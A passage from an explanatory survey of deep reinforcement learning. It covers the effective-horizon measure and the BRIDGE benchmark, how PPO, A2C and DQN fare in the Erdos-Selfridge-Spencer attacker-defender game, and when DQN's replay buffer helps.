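3. Average the returns, find the best sequence, and settle on its first action.
4. Move on to the next step and repeat.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) uses a small example to show why k sometimes has to be larger than 1. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest path. On the ridge, one turn leads to the finish and a reward of 1, and the other leads into a chasm. In the forest, both turns are worth 3/4 on average. If the runner turns at random, the ridge is worth 1/2, so GORP with k = 1 chooses the forest. With k = 2, GORP tries both turns on the ridge separately and finds the reward of 1.

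GORP settles T moves. For each one it plays Aᵏ × m episodes of T steps, so it uses T²Aᵏm steps in total. The *effective horizon* combines k and m into a single number:

H = k + log_A m

Here m is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy, and k is the search depth that minimizes H. GORP then needs T²Aᴴ steps in total. For example, if there are 3 actions and the horizon T is 50 steps, with k = 1 and m = 20, then H is about 3.7 and the total is 150,000 steps. The exponent is H, whereas in the worst case it is T.

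GORP still needs more data in longer games. If H stays the same and the game becomes ten times longer, GORP needs a hundred times as many steps, which is ten times as many episodes.

### Three games that differ only in their rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the measure with three games in which only one sequence of moves is correct. The table shows the results for two actions and 20 steps.

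| Reward | Effective horizon | Steps GORP needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the end, only if every move was right | close to 20 | hundreds of millions |
| 1 for each right move until the first mistake | 1 | 800 |
| The same total as in the second game, paid at the end | 1 | 800 |

Their general formula shows where these numbers come from. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of episodes GORP needs per sequence is at most

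m ≈ Q × V* / Δ²

Q is the expected return from playing randomly after a move, V* is the best possible return, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best move and the next best. In the first game, random play wins with probability 1/2¹⁹ after a correct opening move and never wins after a wrong one. Q for the correct move and Δ are therefore both 1/2¹⁹, and V* is 1, so m is about 2¹⁹ and H is about 1 + 19 = 20.

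In the second game, the formula gives a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T, but one episode per action is actually enough. A right move always earns at least 1 more than a wrong move, whatever happens afterwards.

The third game gives no reward until the last step, yet the same reasoning applies. An agent that makes its first mistake on move 7 receives a reward of 6 at the end, and one that makes it on move 8 receives 7. The first and third games both give a single reward after 20 steps, so they have the same reward density and the same longest delay. But random play receives a reward in half of all episodes of the third game, and the size of the reward shows how far the agent got. In the first game, random play receives a reward once in a million episodes. The effective horizon is therefore long here because rewards are rare, not because of delay alone.

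These calculations apply to GORP, which compares complete returns. The third game may well be harder than the second for PPO and DQN, because both algorithms are slow to credit early moves for a reward that comes much later. The effective horizon is the same for both games, so it can't reflect that difference.

Intermediate rewards can shorten the effective horizon even when they are fairly rare. In a 100-step game with two actions and a reward of 1 after every ten correct moves, the effective horizon is at most 10, and GORP needs about 10 million steps. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, for some choice of the correct moves, any algorithm needs at least 511,000 steps. Without the intermediate rewards, that minimum would be about 6 × 10³¹.

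The Atari game *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, is a real example. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for its first 50 steps, with three actions. The worst case for a game of this size is about 10²⁵ steps, while the estimate based on the effective horizon, T²Aᴴ, is about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The T²Aᴴ estimate is still more than a hundred times too high, but the worst-case figure is too high to be useful.

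### Building BRIDGE

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic games based on those people use for deep reinforcement learning, with every state and transition known. It contains 67 games based on Atari, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 MiniGrid worlds. The games have 3 to 18 actions and horizons from 10 to 200 steps.

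A program explored each game by trying every action in every state it could reach. The smallest games have tens of states and the largest have tens of millions. The researchers then merged states with the same screen, rewards and successors. They left out games with more than 100 million states and games where every sequence of moves earns the same total reward.

These limits kept the games short. In most of the Atari games, the agent acts twice per second, so 50 steps cover 25 seconds of play. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, 10 steps were too few to earn any reward and 20 produced too many states, so the researchers chose 15 and adjusted the time between actions. BRIDGE also includes some Atari games several times at different lengths, so its 155 entries are not all independent tests.

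Acting greedily on random play's Q-values was optimal in 104 of the games, about two-thirds. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 77% of those, compared with 29% of the rest. The two-thirds figure is a little less surprising because the property always holds in MiniGrid. In a game whose only reward is for reaching a goal, random play has some chance of success after any move that keeps the goal within reach and none after any other move. Without MiniGrid, the property holds in 71 of 122 games, or 58%.

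### Predicting how long PPO and DQN take

Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on every game, with five seeds and two settings of each algorithm's most sensitive parameter. They compared the number of steps each algorithm took to find an optimal policy with the predictions of five theoretical bounds. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a bound ranks the solved games by difficulty exactly right. The last two columns show the factor by which the median prediction was wrong.

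| Bound | Based on | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median error factor, PPO | Median error factor, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Number of action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| Covering length | Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Effective planning window | Search depth needed if the agent ignores all later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
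| Strategic exploration | States × actions × horizon | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | Search depth plus random play | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The bound for strategic exploration is close in absolute terms but ranks the games badly, as expected, since it is meant for a different kind of algorithm. The planning window ranks them fairly well but gives enormous overestimates. Only the effective horizon does reasonably well on both measures. DQN's and PPO's results have a correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon predicts either algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results do.

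The effective horizon has a smaller advantage over other measures in predicting whether an algorithm will solve a game at all. With the best cut-off, it predicts this correctly for 86% of games for each algorithm. The best other measure is right for 75% of games for PPO, while two other measures reach 85% for DQN. Guessing that DQN solves every game would be right about 75% of the time.

A correlation doesn't show that PPO and DQN work the way GORP does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore designed two hybrids that bring GORP closer to those algorithms. One updates its policy with a gradient similar to REINFORCE's, and the other trains Q-values towards targets like DQN's. They proved limits similar to GORP's for both, but for the first hybrid only in games where k = 1 is enough. The hybrids still settle one move at a time and rely on random play for the rest of the episode, whereas PPO and DQN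 improve all their moves at once.

### Shaped rewards and pretrained policies

A good measure of difficulty should also predict what makes a game easier. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid games with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They used *potential-based* shaping, which gives each state a score and pays the agent the change in score at every step. An agent that walks in a circle ends with the score it started with, so it gains nothing. (The model-written reward that led PPO to walk in circles on *DoorKey* lacked this safeguard.)

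The effective horizon predicted the change in training time well for both algorithms. The planning window predicted some of the effect for DQN and did worse for PPO. The other three bounds don't depend on rewards, so they can't predict any effect of shaping. But this test counted only games that an algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it leaves out the cases where shaping matters most, those where an algorithm succeeds only with shaping.

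In the second test, the researchers replaced random play with a pretrained policy for 82 Atari and Procgen games. The policy had learned either from recordings of human players or from 500 other levels of the same game. They started PPO from this policy and recalculated the effective horizon with GORP following it to finish episodes. The effective horizon again predicted how much PPO's training time changed. Covering length was very inaccurate, and the remaining bounds don't take the starting policy into account.

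These tests are better evidence than the correlations across games because each compares a game with a modified version that has the same length limit but a different difficulty.

Full-length games are harder to study because nobody can list all their states. The researchers instead ran GORP on deterministic versions of seven Atari games, with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. The researchers tuned m separately for each game, which gave GORP an advantage. Even so, random play at the end of each trial evidently still provides useful information in some very long games.

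### Games with an element of chance

GORP memorizes a list of moves, which fails when the same moves can lead to different places. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to games with chance. They modified the BRIDGE games so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the one the agent chose.

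In more than half of these games, always choosing the action with the highest Q-value under random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. The new definition of the effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where A is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest gap in value, across all states, between the best and next-best actions after looking ahead k − 1 steps. With two actions, k = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the effective horizon is about 7.6.

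The corresponding algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the returns of random play, so it can estimate the value of states it has never seen. If k is larger than 1, it improves these predictions with k − 1 rounds of bootstrapping. It then fixes its policy for the current step and moves on to the next, as GORP does.

SQIRL solved 69 of the modified games, while GORP solved 26, PPO 96 and DQN 76. It solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none where both failed. Its training times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's. Of six full-length Atari games, it beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two.

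This is impressive for an algorithm that explores only by random play, but the evidence is less direct than in the deterministic study. Laidlaw and colleagues compared SQIRL's results with those of PPO and DQN, but didn't test how well the calculated effective horizon predicts those results. They also searched for the best k and m in each game, so SQIRL received much more tuning than PPO and DQN. SQIRL still failed at some games that PPO or DQN solved, so PPO and DQN must sometimes succeed in another way.

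### What the effective horizon leaves out

The effective horizon is hard to use for predicting a game's difficulty, because calculating it requires a complete table of the game's states, and anyone who has that table can already compute the best policy. For most games of interest, nobody can directly check whether the effective horizon explains their difficulty.

The effective horizon also does not account for generalization. An agent that has learned to jump over one pit may jump over the next without further practice, which makes a long game with many similar pits easier than its effective horizon suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limit. GORP cannot benefit from such similarities because it works out every move afresh. SQIRL's network can generalize, but the effective horizon depends only on the game.

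In games with a single goal, the effective horizon adds little to the exploration view. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that in such games

H ≤ 1 + log_A( log(2T) / p )

where p is the lowest chance that random play reaches the goal after any move that leaves it reachable. Apart from the small logarithm of T, this depends only on how rarely random play wins. The bound can also be very loose. In an empty 5 × 5 MiniGrid room with a 100-step limit, p is about 1 in 729 and the bound is 8.5, but a more careful calculation puts the effective horizon below 1.64. The measure is more useful in games with several rewards, where it shows whether the early ones point the right way.

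Karwowski and Douglas offer a theoretical reason why greedy play on random Q-values might predict success. They suggest that deep reinforcement learning behaves roughly like an agent that chooses each move as if its later moves would be random. Such an agent does well when this assumption doesn't change the best move, and badly in games like the mountain race. They defined a measure of this mismatch, called *incoherence*, and calculated it for 140 small random games. It correlated only weakly with an estimate of the effective horizon, at 0.24 (plausible range 0.08 to 0.39). They trained no deep reinforcement learning agents for this comparison, so the explanation remains a suggestion.

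The effective horizon is a property of the game, not the algorithm. It can explain why PPO and DQN tend to struggle with the same games, but not why one would beat the other. The two algorithms differ especially when chance is involved, as the rank correlation between their training times was 0.77 in the deterministic games and 0.48 in the modified ones. Neither study tested A2C.

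## PPO, A2C and DQN in the attacker-defender game

The effective horizon is a property of the game, so explaining why one algorithm does better than another takes a direct comparison. The comparison works best in a game where the experimenter knows the best move in every position and can adjust the length and difficulty. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained PPO, A2C and DQN to play such a game, which they took from combinatorics.

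### The rules and the potential

The board has levels numbered from 0 to K, with some pieces on the lower levels. On each turn, the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other set moves up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level K, and the defender wins by destroying all the pieces. The mathematician Joel Spencer described the same game in terms of academic tenure, with a department chair who draws up a promotion list and a dean who either promotes everyone on it and fires the rest, or fires everyone on it and promotes the rest.

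The *potential* φ of a position is the sum of the values of its pieces. A piece at level l is worth 2^−(K−l), so its value doubles with each level it climbs and reaches 1 at the top. The defender can always win if φ is below 1, and the attacker can always win otherwise.

With K = 3 and seven pieces at level 0, each piece counts 1/8, so φ is 0.875 and the defender should win. Suppose the attacker splits the pieces into sets of four and three.

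- If the defender destroys the four, the other three move up to level 1, where each counts 1/4. The potential is now 0.75, and the defender can still win.
- If the defender destroys the three, four pieces move up and the potential is exactly 1. The attacker then splits them two and two, and on the last turn one and one, so a piece reaches the top whatever the defender does.

The proof that the defender can win when φ is below 1 starts with a defender who flips a coin on every turn. Each piece then has an even chance of surviving the turn, whichever set the attacker puts it in. A piece at level l has to survive K − l turns to reach the top, which happens with probability 2^−(K−l), the same as its value in the potential. The average number of pieces that reach the top is therefore φ, however the attacker plays.

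If this average is below 1, sometimes no piece reaches the top, so no attacker can be certain of beating even a coin-flipping defender. Because the game always ends and has no draws, one side must be able to force a win, and in this case it is the defender.

The defender's winning strategy is to destroy the set with the higher potential. The surviving set holds at most half of the total, and moving up a level doubles its value, so the total never rises and stays below 1. A single piece at the top would count 1, so no piece can reach it.

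When φ is at least 1, the attacker needs to split the pieces into two sets that each have a potential of at least 1/2, which is always possible. If the attacker adds pieces to one set in order of value, highest first, the total will reach exactly 1/2. It can't skip 1/2 because both the total and 1/2 are multiples of the next piece's value. At least 1/2 is then left for the other set. The surviving set's potential doubles to at least 1, so the defender can never clear the board.

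### Two ways to make the game harder

Raghu and colleagues varied the starting potential and the number of levels. The starting potential controls how much room the defender has for error. Suppose φ is 0.8 and the attacker offers sets worth 0.42 and 0.38. Mistakenly destroying the smaller set raises the potential only to 0.84, so the defender can recover. If φ is 0.98 and the sets are worth 0.51 and 0.47, the same mistake raises the potential to 1.02, and the defender loses to a perfect attacker.

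All surviving pieces move up together, so a game with K levels lasts at most K turns. The only reward comes at the end, for a win or a loss. Raghu and colleagues say a larger K makes the reward sparser, since the games are longer and the agent gets less feedback per move. In the terms used for the corridor, a larger K lowers the density of the reward and lengthens the delay, but it doesn't necessarily make the reward rarer.

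### A random defender wins at any length

The theorem's proof also shows how often random exploration wins. If the average number of pieces reaching the top is φ, the chance that at least one does is at most φ, so a defender that moves at random wins at least 1 − φ of its games, for any number of levels K and against any attacker. At φ = 0.95, that is at least one game in 20. In Deep Sea, by contrast, random play wins a 20-step game about once in a million attempts.

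The limit is exact with seven pieces and K = 3. A coin-flipping defender wins one game in eight (1 − 0.875) against an attacker who splits the pieces as evenly as possible. Weaker attackers lose to this defender more often, and one who puts all seven pieces in the same set every turn loses seven games in eight.

We can also calculate how much a decisive move raises the chance of winning for a defender who plays randomly afterwards. A mistake is fatal only if the larger set has a potential of at least 1/2. The smaller set then has at most φ − 1/2, so the potential after the correct move is at most 2φ − 1. From there, a random defender wins with probability at least 2(1 − φ). After the fatal move, a perfect attacker always wins. The correct move therefore raises the chance of winning by at least 2(1 − φ), or 10 percentage points at φ = 0.95. In the ten-cell corridor, the correct first move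 raised the chance of success by only 1 in 512, and each extra cell halved that.

This calculation applies at any K, but it uses the potential at the time of the move. Small mistakes can push the potential up towards 1, and late decisions then give a weaker signal than early ones.

The winning strategy also has the property that Laidlaw and colleagues found in about two-thirds of their games: the defender plays perfectly by making the choice that would let fewer pieces through if all its later moves were random. The reward is delayed but not rare, and random play gives a usable signal about the moves that matter. By these standards, the defender's game should stay fairly easy to learn as it gets longer.

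### Results for the defender

In the main comparison, the attacker mostly played perfectly but sometimes used the *disjoint support strategy*, which puts different levels in different sets and makes one set worth more than the other by a random proportion. The defender therefore faced lopsided splits as well as close ones.

The defender received the number of pieces at each level in each of the two sets, 2(K + 1) numbers in all, and chose between two actions. Raghu and colleagues used the public OpenAI Baselines implementations of PPO, A2C and DQN, and trained each with three seeds.

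The researchers first tried a linear network, which has no hidden layers, so each output is just a weighted sum of the inputs. That is enough to play perfectly, since the potential is also a weighted sum. Yet PPO and A2C had trouble with the harder settings. DQN did relatively well on all of them, which surprised the researchers.

They then used networks with two hidden layers of 300 units each. PPO and A2C improved, while DQN mainly became more consistent. All three still did noticeably worse in harder settings. The table summarizes how they compared.

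| Network and setting varied | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Relatively good on all settings | Struggled on harder settings | Struggled on harder settings |
| Two hidden layers, varying φ | Varied least | Mostly matched or beat DQN, but varied more | Worst and most variable |
| Two hidden layers, varying K | Varied more than PPO | Coped best with larger K | Worst and most variable |

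DQN therefore had a clear lead only with linear networks. With the larger networks, its performance varied least as the starting potential changed, but PPO usually scored at least as well and seemed to handle longer games better. A2C came last on both counts.

One possible reason for DQN's success with a linear network is that it needs only the order of its two Q-values to be right. If a network has learned the correct weights multiplied by a positive constant c, DQN plays perfectly however small c is, because it takes the action with the higher value. PPO and A2C turn the same outputs into probabilities. In the position with sets of four and three pieces, the potentials differ by 0.125. With c = 10, a policy that uses the difference directly as its log-odds would destroy the correct set only 78% of the time. Reaching 99% would require a c of about 37.

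At K = 10, Raghu and colleagues gave linear models a *temperature*, an extra parameter that rescales the outputs so that a policy can be decisive without large weights. The linear models still did worse than networks with one or two hidden layers. Indecision therefore can't be the whole problem, though it may explain part of the gap between DQN and both PPO and A2C.

A2C is PPO with particular settings, so the gap between them probably comes from those settings. If the Baselines version of A2C used its usual five-step stretches, a 15-turn game would span three of them, and the result would reach the opening moves only through the critic's estimates. A PPO batch normally contains many complete games of this length, and PPO makes several passes over each batch. The study didn't vary these settings, so it can't show which of them mattered.

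If errors build up in learned values, DQN should do worse relative to PPO as games get longer. PPO's better results at large K fit this view, and fit the noise view less well. But even at K = 15, one-step DQN chains together at most 15 estimates, compared with thousands in the longest combination lock, so small errors have little room to add up.

Three seeds are also few for comparing results this close. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) reports that three of ten runs of another algorithm failed on the simple Pendulum task, even though all ten used identical settings. At that failure rate, about two-thirds of three-run sets would include at least one failure. Raghu and colleagues plotted the minimum, mean and maximum of their three runs, which shows the spread, and they say they chose the network and training settings without extensive tuning. A2C's consistently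 poor results are more convincing than the small differences between PPO and DQN.

The best reinforcement learning algorithm did better than *random search*, which looks for good weights by changing them at random.

### Results for the attacker

To train an attacker, Raghu and colleagues first needed a manageable set of actions. If the attacker had to say how many pieces from each level go into each set, the number of possible actions could grow exponentially with K. They avoided this with a version of the argument about filling a set from the top. The attacker names one level. All the pieces above it go into one set, all those below it go into the other, and the game divides the pieces on the named level so that the two potentials are as close as possible. Even with this restriction, an attacker in a winning position always has a perfect move among the K + 1 choices.

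The opponent was now a perfect defender, and the starting potential was at least 1, so the attacker could always win. Starting potentials close to 1 were the hardest.

DQN did very badly, with an average reward below −0.8 at K = 5 even with the best settings the researchers found. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, it won fewer than one game in ten. The researchers therefore showed attacker results only for PPO and A2C.

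PPO and A2C both learned to attack, but their performance varied greatly with K. When K was small, performance varied less with the starting potential, although results became very inconsistent at low potentials. At K = 15 and φ = 1.1, an attacker trained with PPO could beat the perfect defender.

### Why DQN might fail as an attacker

The change of role altered several things at once, and each could have hurt DQN.

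An attacker that plays randomly is not guaranteed any minimum share of wins. Suppose 32 pieces start at level 0 with K = 5, so that φ = 1. On each turn, the attacker must name the level the pieces are on, because any other choice puts them all in one set, which the defender destroys. Random play picks the right level one time in six, so it wins this game about once in 7,776 attempts. With 1,024 pieces and K = 10, it would win about once in 26 billion. Random play should win more often when the pieces start on several levels or with a higher potential, but wins can become rare as K grows.

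This alone would not explain why PPO and A2C did better, since they also rely on random moves to find their first win. The difference may come from how each algorithm behaves while it is losing. If every game ends in a loss, all of DQN's Q-values move towards −1. DQN then keeps taking whichever action happens to have a slightly higher Q-value, except when it explores. If it explores on a tenth of its moves, it will pick any particular other level only about once in 60 moves. PPO and A2C have near-zero advantages in the same situation, so their choices can stay close to random for longer. DQN explores much more at the start of training, which would weaken this effect.

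The number of actions also rises, from 2 for the defender to 6 for an attacker at K = 5, which worsens DQN's tendency to overestimate action values. With random errors of 0.1 in either direction, the average overestimate rises from 0.05 with 2 actions to almost 0.1 with 6.

A third difference is the rule the network has to learn. The defender compares two weighted sums, while the attacker has to find the level at which a running total passes half the potential. This level can change abruptly when a few pieces move, which makes the attacker's Q-values harder to represent, but it should also make PPO's policy harder to represent.

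The attacker was also less able to recover from mistakes. The defender trained against an attacker that sometimes played badly, so it could survive an error if the next split was poor. The attacker trained against a perfect defender, so it was certain to lose once it let the potential fall below 1. DQN's random moves during training would therefore lose some games it was otherwise winning.

The common explanation that DQN can't deliberately randomize its moves doesn't apply here. Both sides see the whole position and the winning side always has a fixed strategy that works, so DQN shouldn't need to be unpredictable, as it would in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

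Raghu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. They tried different settings for DQN, which makes poor tuning a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. They also point out that for the attacker, K changes both the sparsity of the reward and the number of actions, so their results for PPO and A2C don't show which of the two caused the large variation. Of the four explanations, rare wins seem the most likely to matter at large K, but DQN also failed at K = 5, where random play should still win occasionally from many positions. Training DQN on a buffer that already contained many wins would be a simple way to test whether rare wins caused the failure.

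### Fewer correct moves, but fewer fatal mistakes

Because the correct move is known in every position, Raghu and colleagues could also compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning. They trained a defender by reinforcement learning, with only wins and losses as feedback, and saved every position it encountered. They then trained a second network with the same structure to predict the correct move in those positions.

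The supervised network made a higher proportion of correct moves during play, but the reinforcement learning defender won more games, and its lead grew with K.

To see why, the researchers used the potential to count *fatal mistakes*, moves that take the defender from a winning position (φ < 1) to a losing one. The supervised network made many more of these, and the number rose sharply in longer games. They suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates on the moves that decide the game. This makes sense, because supervised training penalizes every wrong move alike, while in reinforcement learning a harmless mistake usually doesn't affect the reward.

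We would expect this widening gap if fatal mistakes can happen on any turn. A defender with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake per turn would get through 5 turns without one 77% of the time, and 15 turns 46% of the time. With a 1% chance, the figures would be 95% and 86%. The difference between the two defenders therefore grows from 18 percentage points over 5 turns to 40 over 15.

The reinforcement learning defender was more accurate than the supervised network on the last couple of moves, but its accuracy was lower, and roughly constant, earlier in the game. The supervised network's accuracy fell more slowly with distance from the end but much further, so it was also worse on many of the earlier moves. Its higher overall accuracy presumably came from the moves in between.

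Unfamiliar positions could also explain the result. The supervised network learned from positions that the other defender had reached, so its own mistakes could lead it into ones it hadn't learned from. It still made more correct moves overall in its own games, so unfamiliar positions can't have made it a generally poor player, but they could have caused some of the fatal mistakes.

This experiment shows that a network can learn to play better from a single reward at the end of the game than from feedback on every move, even when that feedback is always correct. It doesn't show that the delay itself helps, because a supervised network trained specifically to avoid fatal mistakes might have done better than both.

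In general, a model was more confident when the two sets differed more in potential. Over a wide range, this held even when the model preferred the wrong set, so its confidence would not have been a reliable warning of mistakes.

### Learning the opponent instead of the potential

A defender that had learned to compare potentials would beat every attacker from a winning position. The trained defenders fell well short of this. Raghu and colleagues trained one defender only against the perfect attacker, then tested it against the disjoint support strategy. Its performance dropped sharply, although the new opponent was weaker. Irpan, who worked on the study, gives this as an example of how narrow a learned policy can be.

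The positions a defender sees in training help explain the drop. A perfect attacker offers two sets that are each worth enough to be dangerous, so a defender trained against it sees few very uneven splits and can learn to win without learning to recognize them. For this reason, the researchers mixed the two attackers in the main comparison, so the scores of PPO, A2C and DQN depend partly on the mixture.

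When the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, the resulting defender coped better with the disjoint support strategy than one trained only against the perfect attacker. This comparison used eight seeds.

The attacker did worse when the defender was also learning. It lost at K = 15 and φ = 1.1, where a win is always possible, although PPO had trained a winning attacker from the same starting potential against a fixed, perfect defender. A stronger opponent therefore isn't always harder to learn against, and an opponent that keeps changing may be harder than a fixed one.

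### What else grows with K

The defenders did worse when K was larger, even though random play wins at least 1 − φ of games at any length. Delay and gradient noise may be part of the reason, but adding levels also makes the game much larger, as the table shows. The table's last column counts the positions with a potential of exactly 1.

| K | Most turns in a game | Most pieces a winning defender can face | Positions with φ = 1 |
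|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 202 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | about 2.3 billion |
| 15 | 15 | 32,767 | about 4 × 10²² |

Raghu and colleagues prove that the number of positions grows faster than exponentially with K, between 2 to the power 0.25K² and 2 to the power 0.5K². Going from K = 5 to K = 15 makes the longest game three times as long but multiplies the number of positions by about 10²⁰. An agent at K = 15 will almost never see the same position twice, except near the end of the game, so it has to generalize from a tiny sample.

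The weights also become more extreme as K grows. At K = 3, a piece one level from the top counts four times as much as a piece at the bottom. At K = 15, it counts 16,384 times as much. A small error in the network's estimate of an upper level's weight can exceed the total value of the pieces on a crowded lower level. This difficulty would remain even if the agent got a reward on every turn.

The choice of starting positions matters for the same reason. A defender trained on an easy set, in which most positions were very similar, performed significantly worse on a different set. The researchers drew the starting positions at random for a given potential, but at large K any sample could cover only a small fraction of the possibilities.

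They also trained a defender on a smaller K and then on a larger one. It showed *catastrophic forgetting*, which means that learning the second game damaged its play in the first. One set of weights can play perfectly at both lengths, because adding a level halves the value of every piece and so doesn't change which set has the higher potential. The defender must therefore have learned something more specific to the first game than the potential, and training on the longer game then overwrote it.

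## Does DQN's lead hold in other tasks?

In the attacker-defender game, DQN had a clear lead only as a defender with a linear network, and it failed as an attacker. Results from other tasks are just as mixed. The main argument for DQN is that its replay buffer stores rare wins so it can train on them again, while PPO and A2C soon discard them. If that is right, DQN should do best where rewards are rarest.

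### How often each algorithm reuses a win

A common DQN setup trains on 32 stored steps after every 4 new ones. Each step is therefore used 32/4 = 8 times on average before newer steps replace it, whatever the size of the buffer. With its original settings, PPO makes three to ten passes over each batch, while A2C makes one. DQN therefore trains on a win many more times than A2C does, but not clearly more than PPO.

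The bigger difference is timing. PPO makes all its passes over a batch before it collects the next one, and normally calculates the advantages only once per batch. DQN spreads its eight uses of a step over a long period, about one every 12,500 steps of play if the buffer holds 100,000 steps. Between uses, the estimates for later states may have improved, so the network can learn something new from the same step, which is how a single stored win can keep passing value back to earlier states.

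Eight uses don't take the value very far, though. To move it back one more cell in the corridor, DQN must draw the step from that cell after updating the next one. With a full buffer, this happens about eight times on average before the win leaves the buffer, even if a single draw is enough to correct an estimate. The value of one win in the ten-cell corridor would then have about a 28% chance of reaching the first cell, and in a 100-step game the chance would be almost zero. In real networks, updating one state also changes the estimates for similar states, which can speed this up, but each draw only partly corrects an estimate.

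DQN samples a win from early in training more often, because the buffer then holds few other steps. With a million-step buffer, it will sample a win from step 10,000 about 37 times.

Ordinary replay also doesn't favor rewarded steps. If one stored step in 10,000 carries a reward, about one training example in 10,000 will too. Prioritized replay changes these proportions, but plain DQN doesn't use it.

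### Why PPO might do better

PPO gets varied data from playing several copies of the game at once, and it avoids DQN's tendency to overestimate.

PPO's policy can also be more random in some states than in others. Suppose a path has 20 steps with two actions each, and any wrong move ends the episode. A DQN agent that picks a random action 10% of the time makes the wrong move 5% of the time, so even with perfect Q-values it completes the path in only 36% of episodes during training. PPO can learn to choose correctly 99% of the time on the path, and so complete it in 82% of episodes, while still exploring more in other states.

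Value-based methods can also learn from many copies of a game at once. PQN, which Gallici and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns Q-values this way, without a replay buffer or target network. They tested it on Craftax, a long survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores dungeons. After a billion steps, PQN had earned 16% of the maximum reward and PPO 15.3%. That gap is too small to rank them, but PQN kept up with PPO in a long game without storing old wins, so value learning doesn't always need replay.

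### BRIDGE: DQN wins, but not where rewards are rarest

The broadest comparison uses BRIDGE, the set of 155 short deterministic games. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each algorithm for 5 million steps per game. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 games and PPO in 95. The table breaks down their per-game results and separates the levels from six Procgen games (*CoinRun*, *Heist*, *Jumper*, *Leaper*, *Maze* and *Ninja*) whose only reward is for reaching a goal.

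| Group | Games | Solved by both | DQN alone | PPO alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (one goal) | 33 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Procgen levels with one goal | 23 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Other Procgen levels | 32 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Atari | 67 | 37 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 155 | 93 | 24 | 2 | 36 |

DQN's lead comes almost entirely from the Atari games and the other Procgen levels, where it alone solved 21 games and PPO alone solved none. In the 56 games with a single goal, DQN alone solved three and PPO alone solved two. The replay argument predicts the opposite, because a stored win should be most useful in those games. PPO was also faster in at least 14 of the 25 MiniGrid games that both solved.

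DQN's advantage in the other games may come more from finding the exact best sequence of moves than from remembering any success at all. Laidlaw and colleagues counted a game as solved only if the agent reached the highest possible return. PPO's final policy therefore failed a 200-step version of *Freeway* with a score of 24 out of 25, and one level of *StarPilot* with 9 out of 10. Some gaps were larger, such as in a *FruitBot* level where PPO scored 4 and DQN reached the maximum of 7.

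The test may also have suited DQN because training stopped as soon as one evaluation reached the best return, so the agent didn't have to keep playing that well. A small change in DQN's Q-values can change its choice of action in a state, so it may try a wider variety of action sequences from one evaluation to the next. The researchers evaluated PPO using its most probable action in each state, but they also counted a game as solved if more than half of PPO's training episodes in one round were optimal.

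### Desktop tasks: DQN wins, but with a reward at every step

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a far larger lead for DQN on long tasks in *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces*. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C on 135 desktop tasks, such as copying text or managing files. Each task has one correct script of key presses and mouse actions. They call a task simple if its script has fewer than 8 steps and hard otherwise.

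For each decision, the agent first chooses a type of action, such as a single key, a key combination or a mouse action, and then the exact action, such as one of 92 keys. The table shows the reward, scaled from 0 to 1. Each range covers four versions of the agent, which received task descriptions of different sizes, with three training runs per version.

| Length of task | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
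| Fewer than 8 steps | 0.91–0.92 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 8 steps or more | 0.56–0.61 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.01–0.02 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different ranges for the hard tasks, such as 0.57 to 0.60 for DQN, but the ranking is the same.)

Dong and colleagues rewarded their agents at every step for matching the script, with partial credit for moving the mouse close to the right place. A correct action earned a reward immediately, however long the task was, so the study can't show how the algorithms handle a reward that comes only at the end. Dong and colleagues nevertheless present the results as strong evidence that DQN copes best with long, sparse tasks.

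Correct actions were still rare at first. An agent that picks a type at random and then a key at random finds a particular key about once in 368 tries. Replay should help more here than in the corridor, because the reward is immediate and doesn't have to be passed back through earlier steps. DQN can learn from a lucky key press each time it samples that step from the replay buffer.

Another possible explanation is that PPO and A2C learned to stop before finishing the task. On the hard tasks, A2C carried out only 11% to 13% of the required actions, or about one action in an eight-step task. But in three of its four versions, at least 74% of the actions it took were correct, so those versions probably did so little because they stopped early.

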